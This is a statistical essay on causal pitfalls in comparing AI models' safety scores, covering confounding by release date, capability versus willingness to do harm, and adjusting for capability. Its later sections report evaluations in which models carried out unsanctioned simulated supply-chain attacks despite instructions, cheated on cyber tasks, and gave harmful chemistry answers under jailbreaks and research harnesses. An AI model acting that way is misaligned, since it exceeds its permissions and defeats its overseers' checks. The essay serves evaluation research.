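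OpenAI's research summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, states that the method improves both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training. That causal claim is justified for the controlled pair, but not for the production pair, whose results would have been the same if the method had done nothing in GPT-5 and better data had produced the whole gain. The production pair does show that switching models improved results on these prompts, so any harm from the other changes did not outweigh any benefit from the method.

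Combining the pairs to estimate how much of the production gain came from the method requires assuming that the method had the same effect in GPT-5 as in the smaller model. Under that assumption, the method accounts for 47% of the production gain in mean safety rating (a controlled gain of 0.060 against a production gain of 0.128) and 60% of the gain in the share of replies rated safe (three points against five). Yuan and colleagues suggest, however, that the method suits stronger models especially well. If its effect on the mean rating were twice as large in GPT-5, it would account for nearly all of the gain, and if it were half as large, for less than a quarter. Measuring the effect in GPT-5 would require comparison with a version of GPT-5 Thinking that had refusal training, which the production pair does not include.

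### Comparing many public models

Outside researchers usually can't train such pairs, so they compare existing models that used a method with existing models that didn't. For the difference in average scores to equal the method's effect, the two groups must be exchangeable. König and colleagues write this as

Y(a) ⫫ A for every *a*,

where A is the training that a model actually received, Y(a) is the score it would have had with training *a*, and ⫫ means "is independent of". In plain terms, the models that used the method would have scored the same on average as the others if nobody had used it.

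Release date can easily break this assumption. Suppose a new safety-training method raises a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by two points, and researchers collect 100 models:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| With the method | 10 models, 62% | 40 models, 72% |
| Without the method | 40 models, 60% | 10 models, 70% |

The 50 models with the method refuse 70% of harmful requests on average, and the 50 without it refuse 62%. The method seems to add eight points, four times its real effect, because most of the models that use it are newer. Comparing models of the same age gives the correct effect of two points, but only because nothing else differs between the groups in this example. If the first developers to adopt the method also had the best data, the comparison within each age group would be wrong too. An evaluator couldn't detect this from scores and dates alone.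 König and colleagues point out that judging exchangeability requires experiments or prior knowledge of how the data came about.

Errors from this source can be large, as in research on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods let developers get more from the same resources. Researchers estimate this rate from published models by dividing the yearly improvement by the return to more training data. The estimate is biased if the amount of data developers use is correlated with the quality of their algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, compared the return to data in published models with the return in experiments that kept the algorithms fixed. His rough first-pass estimate is that the observational method overstates algorithmic progress about ninefold. The figure concerns capability, but a collection of published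 safety scores has the same weakness, since nobody assigned the training methods at random.

Choosing which scores to publish adds a further bias. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. If ten equally good variants have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will exceed the variants' true level by about 1.5 points on average. A training method common at such companies would then look better than it is.

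Even an unbiased average may not apply to the model a developer cares about. A study of many model families estimates

τ̄(a, y; Π) = E[τ(a, y; ψ)], with ψ drawn from Π,

the average effect of change *a* on outcome *y* over a collection Π of training recipes. If a safety method adds six points in one family and takes away two in another, the average over both is two points, which is wrong for each. Estimating the effect separately for each family avoids this but needs more models per family, and few large models have detailed documentation.

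The effects of safety training can vary in this way. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether reducing sycophancy, a tendency to accommodate users too readily, would make models refuse more. The researchers altered an internal feature linked to sycophancy during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), then removed the alteration. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised refusal by 2.1% in relative terms in a model with 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). From a starting refusal rate of 65%, that would be an increase of 1.4 percentage points. In a model with 2 billion parameters, refusal fell. The larger model's gain is small and may be partly due to chance, but a developer who tried the method only on the smaller model would probably have abandoned it.

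### Experiments on smaller models

Developers often test ideas on smaller models first because they can afford to train several with each method. Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, and if only the method changes, the estimated effect is causal. König and colleagues describe the drawback as a loss of external validity, meaning that the effect in small models may differ from the effect in the model the developer plans to release. Checking whether it does requires training a larger model. OpenAI's controlled pair has the same limitation when used as evidence about GPT-5.

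Developers can sometimes use small models to predict a larger model's performance very accurately. König and colleagues cite developers who did this for a 67-billion-parameter model, using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions have been less reliable when the training recipe also changed, and conclusions about which data to use can reverse when a developer changes other training settings. Developers also can't use small models to study behaviour that appears only in larger ones. For instance, if a model must reach a certain size before it can recognise a disguised request, developers can't use smaller models to test whether a new training method helps it refuse such requests.

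A developer can instead keep the large model and make the change in a way that takes less compute. To learn what adding refusal examples to the original training would do, it might fine-tune the finished model on them. But fine-tuning is a different change and can have a different effect. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where experiments that use fine-tuning overestimate how much training data a model leaks. Fine-tuning often repeats the same examples several times, whereas a model usually sees an example once in pre-training and may soon forget it. For a similar reason, refusal examples added at the end of training could have a stronger effect than the same examples mixed in early.

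### Giving every model the same preparation

If evaluators suspect that benchmark preparation caused a difference, they can try to equalize that preparation across models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. In the paper, "training on the test task" means using knowledge of the kind of test in training, for example by including question-and-answer data. It doesn't include training on the test's actual questions, which is cheating.

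The researchers applied the idea to 56 base models, which have had no fine-tuning to follow instructions or chat. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices that could amount to training on the test task. Among models trained with equal computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards the gaps were about half a point or less and not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training.

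Two further experiments support this explanation. In the conference version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) reproduced the gap using only older models, by fine-tuning copies of them. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, and further task training for both groups removed the advantage. The researchers also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage when the evaluator checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. When the evaluator instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points, so they had become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more.

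The paper's title describes training on the test task as a confounder, but its causal diagram shows it as a mediator between a model's recency and its score. Both can be correct, depending on the question. Such training is one of the ways recency affects scores, so it is a mediator when the question is why newer models score higher. But if the question is whether a new architecture raises scores, the training is a confounder, because it was introduced at the same time as the architecture and could explain the increase instead.

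After fine-tuning, the evidence that newer models are no better is stronger for knowledge than for mathematics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the direct effect of recency, which excludes any effect of training on the test task, at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% interval for GSM8K therefore runs from about −6 to 6 points, which does not rule out a sizeable real improvement. On two harder benchmarks, the newer models' advantage remained statistically significant, shrinking by only 19% on MMLU Pro and 33% on the most difficult level of MATH. The researchers had not adapted the fine-tuning data to these benchmarks, so the remaining gaps could reflect either real progress or differences in preparation that the fine-tuning did not remove.

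The method assumes that extra preparation eventually stops helping and that every model gets enough to reach that point. Otherwise, models that started with more preparation would keep an advantage. Even if this assumption holds, fine-tuning changes the question from how pre-training affects a model's capability to how well the model adapts to the test task, as König and colleagues objected in 2026. Suppose two models score 50% and 68% before fine-tuning, and both score 70% afterwards. They are equally good for a company that will fine-tune its model for the same task, but the second is better for a company that will use it as it is. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that people rarely use base models without adapting them. This defence is reasonable for base models but weaker for finished chat products, although the researchers found similar results in 36 instruction and chat models.

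The change of question matters even more for safety. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes both versions in the running example on the same refusal examples, and their refusal rates on harmful requests rise from 65% and 69% to 90% each. The original four-point gap might have come from preparation for the test, or from better safety training that made the new version refuse more harmful requests in real use. Fine-tuning on refusals would erase the gap in either case. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator would need training data that teaches the test's format without teaching refusal, such as harmless requests in the same format. If the gap then disappeared while both versions still had room to score higher, that would suggest the gap came from preparation.

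## How capability affects safety scores

Even if two versions had the same preparation for a test, the more capable one may get a different safety score without being any more or less willing to help with harm. To complete a harmful task, a model has to attempt it and then succeed. Let A mean that the model attempts a harmful request and C that it completes the request. Since nothing can be completed without an attempt,

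P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A),

where P(C | A) is the success rate among attempts. Safety training mainly aims to lower P(A), the model's inclination to help. General capability mainly raises P(C | A), which reflects its ability.

Suppose an older version attempts 40% of the harmful requests in a test and succeeds in 25% of those attempts. Its successor attempts only 20% but succeeds in 80%. If each version refuses every request it does not attempt, the results are:

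| Share of all requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 60% | 80% |
| Attempted, but failed | 30% | 4% |
| Completed | 10% | 16% |

The refusal rate improves by 20 points while completed harm rises by six points. A developer checking whether its refusal training worked would look at the refusal rate, while someone worried about misuse of the new version would look at completed harm.

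The attempt rate fell by half and the success rate rose by a factor of 3.2, so completed harm rose by a factor of 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. These factors are the same whichever change is counted first, but each change's contribution in percentage points depends on the order, as it did when a developer changed the model and the test together. Halving the attempts first removes five points of completed harm, and the higher success rate then adds 11. Raising the success rate first adds 22 points, and halving the attempts then removes 16. Completed harm falls only if attempts shrink by a larger factor than success grows. Here, it would have fallen only if the new version had succeeded in fewer than 50% of its attempts.

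The success rate is an imperfect measure of ability, because it depends on which requests each version attempts. Out of 100 requests, the old version attempts 40 and completes 10. Suppose the new version attempts only 20 of those 40. With no gain in ability, it could complete up to 10 of the 20, or 50%, if the 20 it refuses are all requests the old version failed. A success rate of 80% would therefore require greater ability, but 45% would not.

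Capability can also affect whether a model makes the attempt at all:

capability → recognising harm → attempting → completed harm  
capability → succeeding → completed harm

Greater capability can raise or lower completed harm. A more capable model may recognize and refuse more disguised harmful requests, but it may also be more likely to succeed at the ones it attempts. A refusal rate reflects only the first effect because it measures whether the model attempts a request, not whether it succeeds.

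### What the scorer counts

A scorer that counts only completed harm treats a failed attempt as safe. In the example, it would rate the old version 90% safe and the new one 84%, whereas counting refusals would give 60% and 80%.

*AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks that require several steps with software tools, scores models on both their propensity and their ability to complete the tasks. This suits jailbreak testing, one of the benchmark's purposes, because a jailbreak may get past a model's refusals but leave the model too incoherent to carry out the task. A count of refusals alone would then overstate the danger. When evaluators compare versions on such a score, though, a weak model can look safer than its more capable successor just because it fails at the tasks.

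StrongREJECT, another benchmark from 2024, applies a similar idea to written answers. Its grader records whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness)/2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the old version answers 40% of requests with an average quality of 0.25, its mean score is 0.10. If the new version answers 20% with an average quality of 0.80, its mean score is 0.16. These are the same numbers as before, with the quality of the answer in place of the success rate. A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, so part of the increase might reflect better writing and no additional danger.

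Harm scales can also hide the difference between a refusal and a harmless answer. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models from four companies. People rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, giving a 1 to both refusals and harmless answers. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors and produced harmful content in response to a larger share of prompts (the attack success rate). For Claude, that share rose from under 3% to about 20%.

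The size of these increases is uncertain. The paper's summary gives Claude's overall rise as only 10%, and it reports a small fall for GPT on text-only prompts where the underlying rates show a large rise. Both sets of figures agree on the direction of the overall change. Fewer refusals probably explain some of it, but the attack success rate alone can't show whether the newer models' answers were also more harmful when they complied.

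### Changing ability without changing the model

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, changed what a model could do while keeping the model itself fixed. They tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific research. They also measured accuracy on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. For GPT-5.2, with the harmful requests sent as written and three replies to each, the results included:

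| | GPQA accuracy | Refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 62% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| With STELLA | 76% | 95.3% | 0.7% |
| With Biomni | 70% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| With ChemToolAgent | 68% | 84.0% | 15.3% |
| With DrugAgent | 28% | 18.7% | 50.0% |

Harmful answers became more common with two harnesses that raised GPQA accuracy and with one that lowered it. The gains in accuracy could be chance, since ChemToolAgent added only three correct answers on 50 questions and Biomni added four. DrugAgent lost 17, which is much too large a drop to be chance. The study is therefore better evidence that harmful answers can increase while accuracy on science questions falls than that they can increase while it rises.

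The refusal column helps explain why. With DrugAgent, 81% of GPT-5.2's replies were not refusals, compared with 16% with ChemToolAgent. Dividing harmful answers by non-refusals gives a success rate of 61% for DrugAgent and 96% for ChemToolAgent. DrugAgent was less successful per attempt but made about five times as many attempts. These rates are approximate because a keyword search identified the refusals while a panel of AI judges identified the harmful answers. No chemist checked whether the answers would work, and GPQA tests question answering, a different skill from planning a synthesis.

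DrugAgent had a different effect on a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. The refusal rate fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, yet harmful answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Counting only harmful answers would make the combination look at least as safe as the model alone, although it refused far less often. Lee and colleagues caution that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve.

The same study includes a version comparison that is nearly the reverse of the worked example. Without a harness, GPT-5.6-Luna refused 89.3% of the direct requests and GPT-6-Luna only 46.0%. Harmful answers also fell, from 6.0% to 2.7% (nine replies in 150 to four), though the drop is small enough to be chance. GPT-6-Luna may have given harmless answers where its predecessor refused, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages. It may instead have attempted the chemistry and got it wrong, or refused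 in words that the keyword search missed. Lee and colleagues note that the content of the remaining replies can't be determined from the overall rates, so an evaluator would have to read them.

### Inclination and ability in GPT-6 Astra

In tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol carried an unsanctioned, simulated supply-chain attack through to the end in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, while GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra's higher rate could reflect a greater inclination to attack, a greater ability to do so, or both. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 took a smaller set of tests, so its zero is weak evidence that it was safer than Sol. For example, a model with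 a true rate of 5% would complete no attacks in 50 runs about 8% of the time.

The rates for Astra and Sol are completion rates, and Astra's is 4.6 times Sol's. If both models succeeded in the same share of their attempts, Astra must have tried 4.6 times as often. If they tried equally often, Sol must have tried in at least 29.2% of runs and failed in at least 78% of those attempts. Many combinations of attempt and success rates between these two cases would also produce the published figures.

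Other tests show that Astra's ability increased. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra also succeeded more often than Sol on easy, medium and hard security challenges. The difference between 29.2% and 6.3% therefore doesn't show a 4.6-fold increase in willingness.

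Greater ability probably does not explain the whole increase either. AISI's finding of more frequent attacks covers a range of unsanctioned activity as well as completed attacks, which suggests that Astra made more attempts, although even a partial attack takes some skill. OpenAI found the opposite tendency in realistic browsing and office work, where Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. AISI ran its tests with Astra's cyber safeguards switched off and named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation, so the rates may not carry over to real use.

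Attempt rates would narrow the possibilities. AISI published some in July for a different set of cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These rates depend less on whether a model can complete what it attempts. But the tasks were different, so dividing Sol's 6.3% by its 12.6% would not give a meaningful success rate.

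An evaluator could also measure ability separately by authorising both models to carry out the same simulated attack. If Sol succeeded in 30% of runs and Astra in 90%, and these success rates also held for unauthorised attempts, Sol would have attempted the attack in 21% of AISI's runs and Astra in about 32%. Astra would be about one and a half times as likely to attempt the attack and three times as likely to succeed when it tried. The success rates might differ for unauthorised attempts, though, because a model acting on its own initiative may try only when an attack looks easy.

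### Safety scores that follow capability

Most safety benchmarks don't separate attempts from successes, so researchers have looked for the influence of capability by comparing scores across many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. In symbols,

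capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ,

where B is the table of rescaled scores, PC₁ holds the weights and *i* is a model. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. Finally, they calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer:

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
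| ETHICS (recognising moral considerations) | 82% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81% |
| MT-Bench (conversations that people prefer) | 79% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| WMDP (lacking dangerous knowledge of biology) | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability. They warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one.

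"Safetywashing" treats correlations below 40% as low, but a low correlation is hard to establish with only 26 models. The usual 95% interval for the jailbreak correlation of −31% runs from roughly −63% to 8%, and it should be wider still because some of the models are closely related. The paper also considers benchmarks with strongly negative correlations, such as WMDP, not very prone to safetywashing, because greater capability lowers the score. That is correct for the paper's purpose, but in a version comparison a strong negative correlation is as troublesome as a strong positive one, since a gain in capability could hide a real improvement in safety.

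For some measures, the link with capability follows from the formula. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Where *c* is the model's confidence and *p* the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, the score is

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

Only the (p − c)² term of the Brier score measures miscalibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy across language models. When they used only the square root of the calibration term, the correlation with accuracy was 20.1%.

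No formula connects capability with resistance to jailbreaks or with sycophancy, and release date could confound their correlations with capability, as it can confound comparisons of training methods. *Safetywashing* sometimes uses causal language, such as when it says that developers can raise scores on many safety benchmarks simply by increasing capability. The researchers have since accepted that their correlations do not establish causation and that the results depend on which models and capability benchmarks they chose. For example, if developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. A strong correlation is therefore a reason to suspect that capability explains a difference between two versions, but whether to adjust for capability depends on the causal question.

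### Looking at individual questions

A total score can combine questions that measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a non-profit research institute, therefore analyses answers to individual questions. Ai2 used the results of 100 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. The method estimates a small number of underlying traits for each model without being told which benchmarks concern safety. Two traits emerged, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. Benchmark scores had these correlations with them:

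| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP (lacking dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Ai2 states that strong performance on benchmarks such as HarmBench goes with safety, despite the minus signs in the safety column. It does not explain the signs, but they probably appear because a trait estimated this way has no natural direction. Reversing the scale and all the weights fits the data equally well, and here higher values seem to mean less safe. The sizes of the correlations do not depend on the direction, and they indicate that HarmBench mostly measures safety in this analysis, while BBQ mostly measures reasoning. A new version could therefore improve on BBQ just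 by following its questions better.

Both studies find that WMDP scores fall sharply as capability rises, but their results on jailbreaks differ. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat less well, with correlations between −28% and −43%. In BenchMIRT, the correlations between reasoning and scores on jailbreak benchmarks are mostly weak and positive. The studies used different models and different attacks, which may explain the difference. An evaluator can't assume that a correlation found in one collection of models holds for the two versions she is comparing. All of Ai2's models date from March 2025 or earlier.

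Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, carried out a similar analysis using safety benchmarks only. They collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks and fitted, for each benchmark,

P(safe response) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, θ describes the model, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates models. Statisticians call θ "ability", but here it means a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards and need not reflect capability. Take a question with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. A model with θ = 0 gives the safe response 50% of the time and a model with θ = 0.5 does so 73% of the time. On a much easier question, with *b* = −2, the rates are 98% and 99%, so the question hardly separates the two models.

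Among the 134 models with complete data, three factors explained 77% of the variation in θ across benchmarks, while a single overall safety factor explained only 47%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and another test of refusing harmful requests were at one end of refusal strictness, and a test of over-refusal was at the other. Averaging these benchmarks into one safety score would partly cancel out the behaviour they measure.

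The eight benchmarks include no general capability test, so the analysis can't show how much each factor reflects capability. The truthfulness factor may well reflect it, because TruthfulQA helps define the factor and had an 81% correlation with capability in *Safetywashing*. But the other benchmark that defines the factor, Do-Not-Answer, tests refusal of harmful requests, which makes the factor hard to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the labels and that the data do not clearly favour three factors over two.

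An auditor can use the same method to detect when a company has changed the model behind an API. The auditor gives the model 40 questions, estimates θ again and compares it with the earlier estimate. A test of this length could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among the 134 models on at least one benchmark. The remaining 41 pairs had similar values of θ but disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions, so the auditor can also compare individual answers. When the researchers tried this on 16 API endpoints, with 500 questions each, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A shift in θ can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but the cause could be new safety training, a new filter or greater capability.

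## Whether to adjust for capability

In the running example, the refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 65% to 69%. Suppose capability, measured on a composite scale from 0 to 100, also rises from 50 to 70. Many safety scores correlate with capability, so an evaluator may want to know how the versions would compare if they were equally capable. Adjusting for capability can give that comparison, give a different one, or introduce an error, depending on why capability and refusal are related.

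*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) gives general rules for deciding which variables to adjust for. It calls a variable a good control if adjusting for it brings an estimate closer to the effect of interest, and a bad control if adjusting for it moves the estimate further away. To estimate a total effect, an analyst should block every non-causal path between the change and the outcome, leave the causal paths open, and avoid opening new non-causal paths. A common shortcut is to adjust for anything fixed before the change and for nothing that the change affects. The paper shows that this shortcut can fail because a variable fixed before the change can be a bad control and a variable affected by the change can be a good one. Capability can provide examples of both.

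### When stronger models get more safety training

Developers may give stronger base models more safety training because they expect those models to do more damage if misused. Capability is then a confounder:

base capability → safety training  
base capability → refusal  
safety training → refusal

Base capability means a model's capability before its safety training. Suppose that extra safety training raises the refusal rate by three points and each point of base capability raises it by half a point. If the models with extra training have an average base capability of 70 and the others have an average of 50, the first group's refusal rate will be 3 + 0.5 × 20 = 13 points higher. Comparing models of equal base capability gives the correct effect of three points.

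Adjusting for base capability can work even if developers don't base the amount of safety training on it. For example, a well-funded company might build stronger base models and also do more safety training. The adjustment still removes the resulting distortion, as long as funding affects refusal only through base capability and safety training.

Outsiders usually know only the finished model's capability, and adjusting for it can give a different answer than adjusting for base capability. Suppose the extra training also lowers a model's capability by eight points. It then raises refusal by three points directly and lowers it by four through the drop in capability, for a total effect of −1. Adjusting for base capability gives this total, but adjusting for finished capability gives +3 because it leaves out the effect through capability.

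Even base capability can be a bad control. Imagine that a company's budget affects both safety training and base capability, while the quality of its training data affects both base capability and refusal:

budget → safety training  
budget → base capability ← data quality  
data quality → refusal

Base capability is a collider here. If it has no effect of its own on refusal, the unadjusted comparison is correct, and adjusting for base capability creates bias even though developers set that capability before safety training began. Cinelli and colleagues call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram.

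If base capability also affects refusal, both the adjusted and the unadjusted estimates are wrong, and which is worse depends on the strengths of the arrows. For example, suppose every variable is measured in standard deviations and each of the four arrows from budget and data quality has a strength of 0.5. If capability's effect on refusal is also 0.5, not adjusting for capability overstates the effect of safety training by 0.125, while adjusting understates it by 0.067. If capability's effect is only 0.2, not adjusting overstates the effect of safety training by 0.05, while adjusting still understates it by 0.067, so adjusting is slightly worse.

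These diagrams concern the effect of safety training across many models. They give no reason to adjust for capability when an evaluator sends the same requests to two versions, because capability then does not affect which version answers.

### When the new version is more capable

For the swap from old version to new, capability is a mediator, as in the first diagram of the running case, where the version affects refusal both directly and through capability. The simplest equation for that diagram is

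refusal = a + dN + b × capability,

where N is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old. The slope *b* is the number of points of refusal that one point of capability adds, *d* is the direct effect of the new version, and *a* is a constant. Subtracting the old version's equation from the new version's gives

4 = d + 20b.

If *b* is 0.5, the 20-point gain in capability adds 10 points of refusal. The total effect is +4, so the direct effect is −6. This means the old version would refuse 75% of harmful requests if its capability were 70, six points more than the new version.

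Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Reporting −6 as the effect of switching versions would be a mistake, which Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias, because part of the switch's effect comes from making the model more capable. The −6 also doesn't show that the safety training got worse, because the direct effect includes every change that didn't work through capability, such as a deliberate decision to give safe partial answers where the old version refused.

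The two versions can't supply the slope. Their scores give one equation with two unknowns, *d* and *b*, and every row of this table fits them perfectly:

| Slope (points of refusal per point of capability) | Part due to capability | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.1 | +2 | +2 |
| 0.2 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +6 | −2 |
| 0.5 | +10 | −6 |

The direct effect changes sign at a slope of 0.2, which is the four-point rise in refusal divided by the 20-point rise in capability. An evaluator can calculate this break-even slope without data from other models, but it is still subject to sampling error in the refusal rates. With 1,000 requests sent to both versions, the interval for the rise in refusal is 1.7 to 6.3 points, so the break-even slope could be from about 0.1 to 0.3.

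The equation also assumes that the slope is the same in both versions. Suppose it is 0.5 in the old version and 0.1 in the new one. At a capability of 70, the old version would refuse 75%, so the direct effect is −6. At a capability of 50, the new version would refuse 67%, so the direct effect is +2. An evaluator who reports a single direct effect should therefore state the capability level it applies to.

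Equal capability is also ambiguous unless someone specifies how to achieve it. A developer could raise the old version's capability with more pre-training, longer reasoning or better tools, and each might affect refusal differently. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the STELLA harness raised GPT-5.2's science accuracy by 14 points and lowered its refusal rate by 3.4 points. The slope of refusal rate against accuracy would be about −0.24, although a harness changes more than a model's ability.

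### Borrowing a slope from other models

Two versions aren't enough to estimate the slope, so the evaluator has to take it from other models and assume it applies to this pair. Published results give little reason for confidence in any particular value. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of how inclined models are to take risky actions as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

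Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured capability as the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, capability had a correlation of 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the researchers expanded the set to about 40 models, the correlations became 0.34 and −0.16. Both shifts are small enough to be due to chance, so they are evidence that such estimates are imprecise rather than that the relationship changed.

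A correlation has to be converted into a slope before anyone can use it for adjustment:

slope = correlation × (spread of refusal / spread of capability).

As an illustration, suppose that refusal rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and capability has one of ten. The slope is then 1.5 times the correlation. Wang and colleagues used rank correlations, and none of these benchmarks measures exactly the refusal rate in the running example, but treating the figures as if they applied gives these results for the same two versions:

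| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Slope | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | 0.10 | 0.15 | +1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues: jailbreaks, 21 models | 0.08 | 0.12 | +1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues: jailbreaks, 41 models | 0.34 | 0.51 | −6.2 |
| Wang and colleagues: blackmail and leaks, 40 models | −0.16 | −0.24 | +8.8 |

Even using the third row alone, the adjusted difference could be positive or negative. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.03 to 0.60, so the adjusted difference could be anywhere from about +3 to −14.

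The choice of safety score also affects the correlation with capability, even within one benchmark. In R-Judge, models decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Wang and colleagues found that the average of models' accuracy on safe records and their accuracy on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. Among the first nine models they tested, the correlation for safe records alone was 0.85, so an evaluator who stopped at nine would have adjusted for capability using a slope several times too steep.

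Models from a single developer share methods and policies, but there may be too few of them to estimate a useful slope. In the same study, some companies contributed only four models, and the correlations within companies differed in sign, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks. Pooling companies is also a problem, because if the companies with more capable models also have stricter policies, the slope will partly measure the policies. After adjustment for capability, the company that made a model still accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in one safety measure and over half in the other.

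Another option is to look at earlier updates. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark concerning human rights in people's lives, scored 15 models on capability and on avoiding harm, with higher harm scores meaning safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm. Dividing the difference in harm score by the difference in capability gives slopes of about 0.18 and −0.13, although neither pair consists of successive versions in one product line.

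A slope from such pairs can show whether an update gained more or less safety than is usual for its gain in capability. If earlier updates typically added 0.3 points of refusal per point of capability, the new version in the running example is two points below that trend. The slope isn't the effect of capability, because the versions in each pair also differ in safety training, data and other ways. The evaluator can reasonably report the two-point gap as a comparison with past updates, but not as a direct effect.

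### Causes that capability and refusal share

A very precise slope can still be wrong. Suppose that better training data raises both capability and refusal:

version → capability ← data quality → refusal

Some of the slope across other models then comes from data quality. If data quality accounts for half of the 0.5 slope, each point of capability adds only 0.25 points of refusal, and the direct effect is 4 − 5 = −1 instead of −6. If it accounts for more than 60%, the direct effect is positive.

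Matching models on capability doesn't solve this problem. An old model with a capability score of 70 is unusual for its generation and probably had very good training data, while a new model with the same score may have had ordinary data. If good data also raises refusal, the old model will refuse more for a reason unrelated to its generation. The adjustment would then make the new generation look worse than it is.

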